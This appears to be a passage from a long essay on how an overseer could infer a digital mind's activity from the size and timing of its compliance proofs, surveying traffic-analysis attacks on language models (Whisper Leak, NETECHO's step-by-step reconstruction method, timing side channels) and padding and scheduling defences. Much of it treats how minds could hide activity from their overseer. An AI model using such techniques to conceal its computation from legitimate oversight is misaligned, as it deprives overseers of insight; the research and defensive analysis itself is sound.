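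An overseer of digital minds could look for pairs whose activity rises and falls together. A correlation of 0.05 between two minds reaches five standard errors after 10,000 ten-minute intervals, or 69 days. A million minds form about 500 billion pairs, so chance alone would produce more than 100,000 false matches at that threshold. Raising the threshold to 7.5 standard errors would remove nearly all of them, but detecting the same correlation would then take 156 days. The overseer would first have to subtract common rhythms, because otherwise any two minds that slept at night would appear to be connected.

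### Recognising a mind under a new identifier

A mind could try to prevent a long record by filing its proofs under a new identifier every month. This fails if the overseer can recognise its habits. Picking one mind out of a million takes about 20 bits. Suppose that minds' average activity at a given hour varies between minds by half the standard deviation of a single interval. A month provides 180 intervals at that hour, and comparing the averages under an old and a new identifier gives

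$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2) \approx 2.3 \text{ bits},$$

where $\rho$, about 0.98, is the correlation between two monthly averages from the same mind. Nine independent habits of this kind would be enough. Activity at neighbouring hours is not independent, but the overseer could also use weekends, delays and unusual pauses. It would not even need habits if only one mind changed its identifier on a given day, so all minds should change at the same moment.

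Zcash shows how well habits can link records. Users can move coins from a public address into a shielded pool and later withdraw them to another public address. The proofs hide which deposit funded which withdrawal, but the amounts and times of both are public. Quesnelle, in *On the linkability of Zcash transactions*, found 10,075 pairs of deposits and withdrawals whose amount had entered the pool exactly once and left exactly once. These pairs contained 31.5% of all coins that had ever entered the pool, and in 96% of the pairs the withdrawal came within two hours of the deposit. Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of Anonymity in Zcash*, linked 69.1% of the value withdrawn to its likely source, mostly by recognising the habits of the currency's founders and of the miners who create new coins.

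Those habits were unusually regular, and ordinary users were harder to trace. In *Privacy Aspects and Subliminal Channels in Zcash*, Biryukov, Feher and Vitto (2019) removed the easily recognised mining transactions and could match only 8,954 of the remaining 107,772 withdrawals by exact amount. They estimated a false positive rate of up to 14.7%, based on how often amounts unique in the first half of Zcash's history reappeared in the second.

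Railgun, a privacy system on Ethereum, resembles a compliance scheme because it uses zero-knowledge proofs to check deposits against a blocklist. A flagged deposit can only go back to the address it came from, so anyone can see the result of the check. In *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility*, Huseynov, Shahzaib and colleagues (2026) linked 17.65% of withdrawals to deposits by looking for reused addresses and other habits. Half of the withdrawals they linked with certainty came within 0.84 days of the deposit, though people who reuse addresses may withdraw sooner than most.

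Standardizing the amounts does not remove these habits. Tornado Cash accepts only deposits of standard sizes, but in *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash*, Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) still traced 5.1% to 12.6% of withdrawals through reused addresses and payments between addresses. The timing of equally sized proofs could likewise identify the minds that send them.

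### Intersection attacks on anonymous groups

Minds could instead file proofs anonymously as members of a group, so that the overseer knew only that some member had sent each one. If it could tell that several proofs came from the same member, it could list the minds that were running each time and keep only those on every list. In a group of $N$ minds, each running independently a fraction $q$ of the time, the expected number of innocent minds left after $k$ proofs is

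$$(N-1)q^k.$$

If a million minds each run half the time, 20 proofs leave about one innocent candidate. If each mind runs 99% of the time, it takes about 1,375 proofs to narrow the field that far. If every mind files in every interval, busy or idle, the lists are identical and comparing them rules out no candidates.

The attack is harder when the overseer cannot tell which proofs belong together. According to *A Least Squares Approach to the Static Traffic Analysis* (2019), the first disclosure attack on anonymous messaging had to solve an NP-complete problem, a type with no known fast general method. Later attacks, including the one on Signal, use averaging to avoid this, but they give estimates instead of certain answers.

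Public rules can also shrink an anonymous group without guessing about habits. Guo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Anonymity Gap*, studied 186,356 withdrawals from Railgun and a similar system, Hinkal. For each withdrawal, they counted the addresses the money could have come from, excluding, for example, deposits of a different currency. Tracing these restrictions back through earlier transactions reduced the number of candidates by 40.1% to 59.0% on average, depending on the network. In 1,228 cases, only one address remained. In a compliance scheme, a predicate that applied only to some minds could narrow a group in the same way.

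### How privacy loss accumulates

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that covers averaging, linking and any other method that the overseer might invent. Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *NetShaper*, apply it to the size and timing of internet traffic. In each short interval, their system measures how much data is waiting, adds random noise to the result, and sends that amount, using dummy data if necessary. A randomised method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs $d$ and $d'$ and any set $R$ of possible outputs,

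$$P[M(d)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}P[M(d')\in R]+\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, unrelated to the shifts above. When $\delta = 0$, an output can multiply the overseer's odds between the two inputs by at most $e^\varepsilon$, whatever else the overseer knows. The designer chooses which inputs count as neighbours, which determines what the guarantee protects.

Sabzi and colleagues note that the guarantee weakens as traffic continues. In the simple bound, $k$ releases with a loss of $\varepsilon$ each have a total loss of at most $k\varepsilon$. The advanced bound is usually much lower for long records. If each release has $\delta=0$, then except for a failure allowance of $\delta'$, the total loss is at most

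$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')} + k\varepsilon(e^\varepsilon-1).$$

The first term grows with the square root of the number of releases because random errors partly cancel. The second grows in proportion to $k$ but is small at first if $\varepsilon$ is small. The table uses $\varepsilon=0.01$ per interval and $\delta'=10^{-6}$.

| Length of record | Intervals | Simple bound | Advanced bound |
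|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 144 | 1.44 | 0.65 |
| One year | 52,560 | 526 | 17 |
| Ten years | 525,600 | 5,256 | 91 |
| Thirty years | 1,576,800 | 15,768 | 224 |

A total $\varepsilon$ of 1 limits the change in the odds to a factor of 2.7, but a total of 17 allows a factor of 24 million, which guarantees very little. By ten years, the second term of the advanced bound is larger than the first, so the total no longer grows with the square root of the number of intervals. Keeping the total to 1 for thirty years would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00015 per interval. With the most common kind of noise, the noise would have to be nearly 7,000 times as large as the biggest difference it must hide.

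These totals apply to facts that affect every interval, such as a lasting trait or a daily habit. If a secret affects only one interval, and the noise in other intervals does not depend on it, its loss stays at 0.01 however long the overseer keeps the record. Noise can therefore protect what a mind did on one afternoon much more easily than its lasting traits.

### Limits on how long the overseer keeps records

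A law could require the overseer to delete metadata after a fixed time, which would limit $n$ in every calculation based on averages. If the overseer knew the example mind's usual average and required a shift of five standard errors, ten years of independent intervals would let it detect a lasting 1.4% rise in typical trace length. With 30 days of data it could detect a 16% rise, and with one day the length would have to more than double. The smallest detectable shift is inversely proportional to the square root of the retention period, so a modest cut achieves little. Halving the period makes that shift only 1.4 times as large.

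Deleting old records would also protect minds from methods of analysis not yet invented. Blockchains show the danger of keeping everything, because anyone can apply a new method to every past transaction.

The overseer could comply with a deletion rule and still keep most of what it had learned. A cumulative sum test needs only one stored number, and 144 running averages are enough to describe a mind's typical day. The rule would have to cover summaries, alarms and any software trained on the records, and forbid passing them to another agency. Minds would also have to trust the overseer to obey, since it could not easily prove that no copies remained. For the same reason, a differential privacy guarantee should count everything the overseer has ever received, including data it says it has deleted.

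Some records may need to last longer, because a mind accused of an old violation might want to show that it had filed valid proofs, and investigators might want to recheck them. The overseer could keep the commitments and a statement that all proofs for a given month were valid, and delete each proof's size and arrival time. It would be safer if the overseer never received those details.

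## How much of a mind's life could be inferred from the record

An overseer that notices a change in a mind's habits still has to work out what the change means. It might draw inferences at three levels. The first is activity, meaning whether the mind is idle, busy or under strain. The second is the kind of thought, such as planning, remembering or simulating someone. The third is the content of the thought, such as which plan or which memory.

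Nobody has kept such a record of a digital mind. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who have tried to infer what language models, AI systems that read and write text, are doing from the size and timing of their encrypted traffic. Human phone records and response times offer another comparison. Any figure for a digital mind based on this evidence is an estimate.

### Activity and strain

Activity is the easiest level to infer, because trace length directly measures how much a mind computed. To infer strain, the overseer would have to assume that a mind computes more when it finds something difficult. Some evidence supports this for reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The number of tokens (words or parts of words) they write is a rough measure of effort. MIT News describes a study in which de Varda and Fedorenko gave the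 same problems to people and to reasoning models. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic was the least demanding for both, and puzzles with coloured grids were the most.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation in that study was 0.97 between the averages for seven types of task, but only 0.57 between individual problems of the same type. Hu and Wang tested two other models on six types of task and found correlations of about 0.89 between types and from 0.24 to 0.91 within them.

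An overseer looking at one interval is in a similar position to someone comparing individual problems. If effort and difficulty are both normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, a correlation of 0.57 means that the effort spent on a problem gives only about 0.28 bits of information about its difficulty. The example mind's rounded trace length can leak 3.3 bits, so on this estimate less than a tenth of that would concern how hard the mind found its work.

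Trace length also depends on things other than difficulty. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the length of a question alone correlated at 0.669 with how long people took to answer it, and the researchers had to remove this effect before comparing people with models. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match between human and model effort on tasks with made-up words. Hu and Wang also describe models trained to imitate a reasoning model's output. These kept its long-winded style, but their average correlation with human effort was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. Two minds that found a problem equally hard could therefore produce traces of very different lengths if their training differed.

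An overseer can avoid some of these problems by comparing a mind only with its own past. BiAffect, a research project on bipolar disorder, uses a phone keyboard that records the timing of keystrokes but not the text. Small early studies linked typing patterns to the severity of depression and mania. The researchers could find this link because they also had clinical ratings of each person's mood. Without such ratings, an overseer might see that a mind's traces had been longer for a month, but could not tell whether the cause was depression or a demanding new job.

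### Kinds of thought

Psychologists have long used timing to study mental steps they cannot observe. In 1868, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders measured how quickly people reacted to a signal with and without having to choose between responses, and took the difference as the time needed to choose. In 1966, the American psychologist Saul Sternberg asked people to memorize up to six digits and then say whether a new digit was among them. They took about 38 milliseconds longer for each digit they had memorized, whether the answer was yes or no. If they had stopped searching when they found a match, the increase should have been only half as large for yes as for no. Sternberg concluded that they compared the new digit with every memorized digit in turn.

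Other psychologists later showed that people could produce the same response times by comparing all the digits at once, if each comparison slowed as the list grew. So even in a careful experiment, the same timings can fit more than one mental process. Donders and Sternberg also knew what task each person was doing, because they had set it. An overseer would know how much a mind had computed, but not whether it had searched its memory.

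The overseer could run something closer to an experiment if it controlled some of what the mind read. According to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), reasoning models use more tokens on information that conflicts with common associations. Psychologists use similar delays in people to measure implicit bias. An overseer that sent minds official letters could vary the wording and compare the traces recorded while each mind was reading.

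*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether traffic reveals what kind of task a language model is working on. The researchers sent 60 prompts to ten models, 100 times each, drawing the prompts from six categories that included summarizing, writing code and solving logic puzzles. For each model, they trained a classifier on the traffic from 48 prompts and tested it on the other 12, then repeated this with different prompts held back.

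| What the classifier used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 17% |
| Total volume of the response | 37% |
| Timing of the response | 55% |
| All features of the response | 67% |

Total volume, the closest equivalent to trace length, made the classifier 2.2 times as likely to be right as a random guess. With all features, the classifier most often confused code with mathematics, because both tend to produce step-by-step answers.

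A sequence of measurements can reveal more than a total. Pouryousef and colleagues also studied teams of AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks, on ten types of task such as bargaining, fixing bugs and analysing contracts. Even without knowing sizes, the researchers could identify the type of task from the rhythm of the traffic 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A mind's work might have a similar rhythm over several hours. But a classifier that scored 83% on teams organized in one way scored only 52% on teams organized in another, so patterns learned from one mind might not apply to another.

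As a rough estimate, an overseer with labelled examples from the example mind might identify the broad kind of thought in an interval twice as often as by guessing. Without labels, it could still group intervals with similar patterns, but would not know which group was planning and which was remembering.

### Whisper Leak: finding one topic among many

Whisper Leak, an attack developed at Microsoft against chatbots, is the best-known evidence that metadata can reveal content. Chatbots usually send an answer while they are still writing it, often one token at a time. Encryption hides the text but not the size of each piece of data or the time between pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone watching the connection could use this information to tell that a user had asked about the legality of money laundering.

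The researchers used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about money laundering, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent the models 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They trained three types of classifier on the sizes and timings of the encrypted responses, and held back 20 versions of the money-laundering question for testing.

The classifier's score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. Random guessing would score about 50%, because almost half of the conversations were about money laundering.

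McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but their table shows 13 at 98% or more and 17 above 97%. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Sizes were usually much more informative than timing. For Mistral Large, the best classifier scored 100% using sizes alone, but none scored above 64.3% using timing alone.

Real traffic contains far fewer conversations about any one topic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. With 100% precision, the projected attack found 20% of the target conversations for 17 models and 50% for eight of those models.

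These projections are less certain than they look. For four models, precision fell from 100% to 10.5% when recall rose from 20% to 50%. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated test conversations would produce that drop. Even if a test of that size found no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 780. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce 13 false alarms, and precision at 20% recall would be only 1.5%. McDonald and Bar Or also warn that they are extrapolating. But they found that the attack improved with more training data, and they expect an observer to become more confident after seeing several suspicious conversations from the same user.

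They tested three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, a model that was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each token | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models tested. Fake packets typically doubled or tripled the amount of traffic.

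OpenAI and xAI fixed their services in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to make changes or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text to each piece of a response. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure too low to be practical, even though the attack still scored 92.9% against this defence in testing. Microsoft may be right, because a classifier that scores well when half of all conversations are about the topic can still produce mostly false alarms when only one in 10,000 is.

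### Recovering whole conversations

Other attacks try to recover the text itself. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites work by Weiss and colleagues, who reconstructed 27% of chatbot responses from the lengths of their tokens and inferred the topic of 53%. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETECHO*, tried to recover both the user's question and the response, including from services with some defences. Their attack works as follows:

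1. Send thousands of questions to the same service, and record the text and traffic of each conversation.
2. Find the recorded conversations whose traffic most resembles the victim's.
3. Have a language model write a response that is similar to those conversations and fits the lengths in the victim's traffic.
4. Guess several versions of the victim's question, send them to the service, and see which produces the most similar traffic.
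5. Add the results to the collection and repeat.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on 1,200 medical and legal conversations, spending about $55 on paid services. They counted an attempt as successful if the recovered text was at least 50% similar to the original, and on average 95% of attempts succeeded.

That threshold was easy to reach for the medical questions, which followed a fixed structure. By one measure of meaning, the questions retrieved in the second step were already 94% similar to the victim's, and the rest of the attack raised this to 96% at most. The legal responses are better evidence, since their character-by-character similarity to the original rose from 42% to 90% on DeepSeek's chatbot. But the victims' questions came from the same datasets as the attacker's, which made good matches more likely than they would be for an unknown user.

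The attack also depended on detailed measurements. For GPT-4o, counting the tokens that arrived together identified the topic only 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing among the ten topics. With token lengths, accuracy rose to 73% to 81%.

An overseer would get only one trace length per interval. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) studies a similar case, in which an observer measures only the total time a model takes to respond. Each token takes about the same time to generate, so the total time reveals roughly how many tokens the response contains. When models classified a text and explained their choice, the explanations tended to be longer for some classes than for others. This let the researchers infer GPT-4o's classification from response time with a success rate of 74.7%. Their prompts included example answers whose lengths also differed between classes,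 which made the attack easier.

An observer who knows the task can infer something about what a mind thought from the trace length alone, if only a few answers are possible. For example, an overseer who knew that a mind had spent an interval deciding whether to accept a particular job might be able to guess the decision from the trace length. The overseer could infer much less about an interval in which the mind could have been thinking about anything.

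### What fits in one proof per interval

The example mind has 80 possible observations per interval, so an overseer guessing its topic from 10,000 equally likely ones would be right at most 0.8% of the time on average, whatever classifier it used. If the mind always proves all ten predicates, the limit is 0.1%. A particular topic could still stand out if it always produced an unusually long trace.

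A ten-minute interval also mixes many thoughts together. Suppose it contains 60 thoughts, whose contributions to the logarithm of trace length are independent and have equal variance. Each thought accounts for 1/60 of the variance in the total. If the contributions are normally distributed, the total reveals only about 0.012 bits about how much any one thought contributed. This case is very favourable to privacy, because a mind that spent the whole interval on one problem would leave a much clearer signal.

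Most of the traffic studies also relied on labelled examples. An overseer could get some from the mind's public life. The mind's employer might know when it worked on a certain project, and anyone could know when it gave a speech. Such labels would help the overseer recognize more work on the same project, but they would be little help in identifying activities the mind never disclosed.

### Reference runs from copied minds

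Unlike a human mind, a digital mind could be copied. An overseer with a copy could give it known books, conversations or problems and record the trace lengths. The overseer could then compare these reference runs with the original mind's record, much as an attacker using NetEcho compares their own traffic with a victim's.

Suppose the overseer suspects that the mind is reading one of a million books, and has reference runs for all of them. In each interval, the mind's rounded trace length matches the reference run for the right book with probability $p$, and otherwise takes one of the other nine values at random. If the ten lengths are equally likely and independent across books and intervals, each interval provides

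$$I(p) = \log_2 10 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{9}$$

bits about which book it is. Identifying one book among a million takes about 20 bits.

| Chance of a match | Bits per interval | Reading time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.32 | 1 hour |
| 50% | 0.74 | 4.5 hours |
| 20% | 0.064 | 52 hours |
| 10% (no better than chance) | 0 | Never |

The crucial unknown is how often a copy would match. If the original and the copy started in the same state, received exactly the same inputs and used no randomness, they would match every time. In language models, randomness can make it harder to identify a user's prompt. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the abstract of a study in which researchers identified which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Across four ways of speeding up the model, accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 100% when the model's answers had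 little randomness, and from 24% to 99.6% when they had more. Guessing would be right 2% of the time.

A copy would also change as it lived separately. Pouryousef and colleagues could distinguish the traffic of two language models built on the same base, one of which had received further training in scientific reasoning. A recent backup might therefore provide good reference runs, but one from ten years earlier might be little more useful for this than a different mind.

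Building a library of reference runs by having copies read a million books, for 4.5 hours each, would take about 500 years of a mind's running time. An overseer that only wanted to detect 1,000 banned books would need about 2.3 hours of reference runs for each, or about three months in total, but it would need more evidence to rule out books that were not on its list. The copies used for these runs would presumably be minds too, with their own claims to privacy and decent treatment.

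A designer should therefore find out who could obtain a copy. Rules that stop the overseer from seizing backups wouldn't be enough if a company sold thousands of copies of the same mind. The scheme could also forbid running copies to interpret compliance records, but the overseer could secretly break that rule more easily than it could demand a new predicate.

### Lasting traits

A record might also reveal lasting facts about a mind, such as its personality or occupation. Evidence for this in humans comes from *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell, 2016), which collected phone records from volunteers and found that it was easy to identify them and infer sensitive facts about them. MindBlog (2016) lists some of these facts, including a relapse of multiple sclerosis, a heart rhythm problem, an abortion and an intention to buy an automatic rifle.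 Boing Boing (2016) quotes the researchers describing their data as "small and unrepresentative".

Phone records are revealing partly because they show whom a person called. A call to a cardiology clinic indicates a heart problem far more directly than the length of the call does. In a compliance record, the closest equivalent to the phone number is a predicate that appears only when something triggers it. If all predicates appear in every interval, the record has no such equivalent.

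Personality is harder to infer. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 between personality test scores and predictions based on Facebook likes, and similar correlations for data on phone calls. Stachl and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, followed 624 volunteers for 30 days and found a median correlation of 0.37 for broad traits. Their data, which included movements, music and choice of apps, were much richer than a record of trace lengths.

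Under a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.37 provides only about 0.1 bits of information about a trait. A longer record might not add much, because averaging measures a habit, such as working late, more precisely without strengthening the link between that habit and personality. An overseer could know to the minute when a mind usually rests and still know little about whether it is conscientious.

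Occupation may be easier to infer, because different jobs require different tools. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a system to recognize which of 50 AI agents someone was using. It was right 86.7% of the time. They then used each person's mix of agents to guess which of 12 occupational groups the person belonged to.

For 3,306 simulated users in occupations that make heavy use of language models, the top three guesses included the right group 73.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses. The figure fell to 58.9% across all 923 occupations in the dataset. For 49 real people, guesses based on the agents they said they preferred included the right group in the top three 69.1% of the time. Accuracy rose as a user's history included more agents.

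A long record could reveal a mind's occupation in the same way if its work involved several activities with recognizable trace lengths. An accountant's record might peak at the end of every tax year, for instance. An observer who saw that pattern could reasonably guess that the mind was an accountant, though a tax lawyer or a busy parent might have a similar record.

### Whether the record amounts to surveillance of thought

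*Machine Learning Against Terrorism* argues that pattern-recognition software can infer sensitive content from metadata, and that people use the word "metadata" loosely. For these reasons, it considers a common defense of mass surveillance, that metadata is less invasive than content, at least partly flawed.

Courts have also become less willing to treat metadata as harmless. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a law that required phone and internet companies to keep all customers' metadata for at least six months. The court found that such data, taken as a whole, could allow very precise conclusions about people's private lives. But it held that the law respected the essence of the right to privacy, because it gave no access to the content of communications.

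In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past phone locations. Investigators in the case had collected 127 days of location records. The court left in place *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which lets police record the numbers someone dials without a warrant. Both newer judgments gave weight to how much a long, detailed record reveals, but neither abolished the distinction between metadata and content.

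A supporter of compliance proofs could argue that their record contains far less than the records in those cases. It need not show whom a mind contacted, where it went or what it read. If every predicate appears in every interval and proofs arrive on schedule, each interval reveals only one of ten sizes, which mostly reflects workload. The attacks on chatbots, by contrast, used many measurements per response and large sets of labelled examples. On this view, an overseer that knows when a mind is busy knows little more about it than an employer knows about a human worker.

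A critic could reply that an employer does not know how hard a human employee was thinking at three in the morning. Phone and location records describe what people do in the world, and human thought leaves no comparable record. A digital mind's computation is its thought, so even information about its activity is information about its mental life. A person can limit what phone records show by leaving the phone at home, but a digital mind under this regime adds to its record whenever it thinks.

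The record would also be very complete. Over ten years, a record with ten possible sizes per interval would contain at most 1.7 million bits, about as much data as the text of a short novel. The overseer could compare all of it with public events, reference runs and other minds' records, using methods that do not yet exist. Random changes to the data might gradually average out. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) notes the same of random padding used against an earlier attack on encrypted web traffic.

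The supporter has the better case about content, because existing evidence gives little reason to think an overseer could infer ordinary thoughts from rounded trace lengths without good reference runs or a short list of possibilities. But a lifelong record would show when a mind rests, when its life changes and perhaps whom it reacts to. Many people would consider this information private even if nobody could infer a single thought from it, so the critic's case about habits is stronger.

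A law that protected only content would therefore leave much of a mind's life exposed. Following *Carpenter*, a regime could require a warrant to analyse more than a week of a mind's record. The overseer could still average a week of independent intervals and detect a lasting rise of about 37% in the example mind's typical trace length, whereas with ten years of them it could detect a rise as small as 1.4%.

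European law suggests a stricter limit. The court in *Digital Rights Ireland* objected that the law under review did not restrict interference with privacy to what was strictly necessary. An overseer needs to know that each proof is valid and covers the right interval, but not how long the trace was, so by that standard it should not receive the length if the mind can hide it without undue burden.

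## Padding the size, time and number of proofs, and what it costs

A mind can hide its trace length by padding it, but the extra work may be an undue burden. The lightest padding adds about half a percent to the example mind's proving work and hides little. The most complete padding multiplies that work by seven, or by far more if the mind is idle most of the time. Nearly all of the extra work comes from proving, because the added steps are empty and take almost no computation to run.

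A designer should first check whether the trace needs padding. If the mind wraps its proof in Groth16, leaves the number of steps out of the statement and delivers the proof at a fixed time, the overseer learns nothing about the trace's length. The trace needs padding when the proof system reveals the length, or when the mind wants to hide the length from the owner of the machines that make its proofs.

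### Rounding the trace length

The obvious method is to round every length up to a multiple of a fixed block size. *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (Nikitin, Barman and colleagues, 2018) explains why this works badly when sizes differ by orders of magnitude. A one-megabyte block makes a 512-byte message about 2,000 times larger but barely disguises the size of a 700-megabyte film.

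They propose a rule called Padmé, in which the rounding grows with the length. For a length $L$:

1. Find $E = \lfloor \log_2 L \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down.
2. Find $S = \lfloor \log_2 E \rfloor + 1$, the number of binary digits needed to write $E$.
3. Round $L$ up until its last $E-S$ binary digits are zero.

For example, 9 is 1001 in binary, so $E=3$ and $S=2$. The last digit must be zero, and 9 becomes 10.

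The example mind's traces have between $2^{30}$ and $2^{40}$ steps. $S$ is 5 in the lowest two doublings, which allows 32 lengths in each, and 6 in the other eight, which allows 64 in each. The overseer can therefore see $2\times32+8\times64=576$ different lengths, or 9.2 bits. Padding lengthens a trace by at most 1/32, or 3.1%, when the trace is just over $2^{30}$ steps. The average increase in work is about 0.5%, because long traces account for most of the work and Padmé rounds them more finely.

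Nikitin and colleagues tested how many files an observer could identify by size alone. Padmé reduced the share from 83% to 3% for 56,517 Ubuntu software packages, and from 87% to 3% for 191,250 YouTube videos. But that observer sees each file once, while an overseer gets a new length every ten minutes. Padmé could leak 9.2 bits per interval, or 1,320 bits a day. If the overseer had perfect reference runs for a million books, it could identify in half an hour, instead of an hour, which one the mind was reading.

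Coarser rounding leaks less. Suppose the permitted lengths are each $r$ times the one before. Traces between $a$ and $ra$ steps, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, have an average length of $a(r-1)/\ln r$, and the mind pads all of them to $ra$. If proving work is proportional to length, padding multiplies the average work by

$$\frac{r\ln r}{r-1}.$$

For powers of two, this is $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$. For a single fixed length, $r$ is 1,024 and the result is 6.94.

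| Permitted lengths | Number visible | Bound per interval (bits) | Bound per day (bits) | Average proving work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | about $2^{40}$ | 40 | 5,760 | 1.00 |
| Padmé | 576 | 9.2 | 1,320 | 1.005 |
| Powers of two | 10 | 3.3 | 478 | 1.39 |
| Powers of four | 5 | 2.3 | 334 | 1.85 |
| $2^{37}$ and $2^{40}$ | 2 | 1 | 144 | 2.69 |
| $2^{40}$ only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.94 |

With two permitted lengths, the amount of work depends heavily on the shorter one. A shorter length of $2^{35}$, halfway along the logarithmic scale, would require 3.58 times the average work. A shorter length of $2^{37}$ would require 2.69 times, because fewer traces then need padding to $2^{40}$.

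Many provers already round the number of rows up to a power of two. A mind that uses one incurs the 39% overhead whether or not it wants privacy, and Padmé would reveal more without saving any work. Padmé makes sense for a prover that splits the trace into segments. With segments of $2^{20}$ steps, the mind would round its shortest traces up to a multiple of 32 segments and its longest up to a multiple of 8,192.

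The cost of a fixed length also depends on whether the mind is paying for hardware or electricity. If its proofs have to keep up with its thoughts, it already needs enough hardware to prove the longest trace in ten minutes, so padding shorter traces to the same length would use more electricity but no more machines.

### Delivering proofs on a schedule

The simplest way to hide proving time is to deliver every proof at a fixed delay after its interval ends, with the delay long enough for the slowest proof. If proofs take between a few seconds and an hour, the mind sends each one exactly an hour after the interval, and the 9.2 bits that the arrival second could leak fall to zero. This adds no proving work, since a finished proof can wait while the prover starts on the next. But the overseer learns of every violation an hour late, which matters if the predicate concerns someone being tortured.

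The mind can pace its output without rewriting its own software. Wu and Ford (2015) built a hypervisor (software that runs virtual computers) that controls the timing of everything leaving the virtual computer. It works with existing operating systems such as Linux and programs in any language.

Random delays have a shorter average wait than a fixed schedule, but they only slow the leak. Suppose the mind adds a random delay of up to an hour, and a new habit makes its proofs take a minute longer. The random delay has a standard deviation of about 1,040 seconds. To detect the change at five standard errors, the overseer needs $(5\times1{,}040/60)^2 \approx 7{,}500$ proofs, or 52 days. Doubling the maximum delay would make the overseer wait four times as long. If proving time is otherwise steady, the earliest arrivals reveal the change much sooner. The shortest of a day's 144 random delays is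 typically about 25 seconds, so the overseer could notice an extra minute within a day or two. A fixed schedule leaks nothing, but its average delay is an hour instead of half an hour.

A fixed schedule requires someone to know how long the slowest proof will take. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, offer an alternative for when nobody does. A program holds back each output until a predicted time. In the simplest version, it works like this:

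1. Start with a short delay, and deliver every proof on that schedule.
2. If a proof is not ready on time, double the delay.
3. Deliver all later proofs on the new schedule, and never go back to the old one.

The overseer learns something new from arrival times only when the mind misses a scheduled delivery. The delay can double at most about $\log_2 T$ times in a running time of $T$. Each doubling can happen at one of at most $T$ moments, so specifying when it happened takes at most $\log_2 T$ bits. The total leak therefore grows very slowly, in proportion to $(\log_2 T)^2$.

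If proving time is proportional to trace length, the example mind's slowest proof takes 1,024 times as long as its fastest, so the schedule's delay can double at most ten times. Each doubling could happen in any of the 525,600 intervals in ten years, so the schedule leaks at most $10\times19=190$ bits in that time. Sending each proof when ready could leak that much in 21 intervals, or three and a half hours. One trace in ten is more than half the maximum length, so the delay would usually reach its maximum within a few hours of starting. From then on, the schedule would behave like a fixed one with a delay up to twice as long as necessary.

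Some systems restart the prediction for every run, which amounts to rounding each running time up to the next doubling. Wei, Harris and colleagues found in *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels* that this version protects some secrets much better than others. They measured how long the Chrome browser took to load each of 200 websites, and had an attacker name the three most likely sites from eight measurements. The defence reduced the attacker's average success rate from 69.8% to 10.7%. But the attacker still identified nearly 9% of the sites more than 90% of the time, and some sites became easier to recognise than without the defence.

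The worst cases were sites whose loading time was close to a doubling boundary. Such a site sometimes finishes just before the boundary and sometimes just after, and the mixture is distinctive. Rounding trace lengths up to powers of two has the same weakness. If one of the mind's habits produces traces close to $2^{36}$ steps, a mixture of padded lengths, some $2^{36}$ and some $2^{37}$, could identify it. A reviewer should therefore look for the most recognisable activities and not rely on an average.

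Wei and colleagues also tested random delays. One setting reduced the attacker's average success from 56.5% to 17% for a program that analyses networks, but left it at 41.5% for the browser.

*Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and Trivedi, 2019) compared several schemes on a small program whose running time depended on the number of ones in a secret binary number. Doubling reduced the ten possible running times to four groups and made the program 39.9% slower on average. Delays chosen by an optimisation program reduced them to two groups, with a slowdown of 43.1%. As with the two permitted trace lengths, placing the boundaries well gave more privacy for nearly the same overhead.

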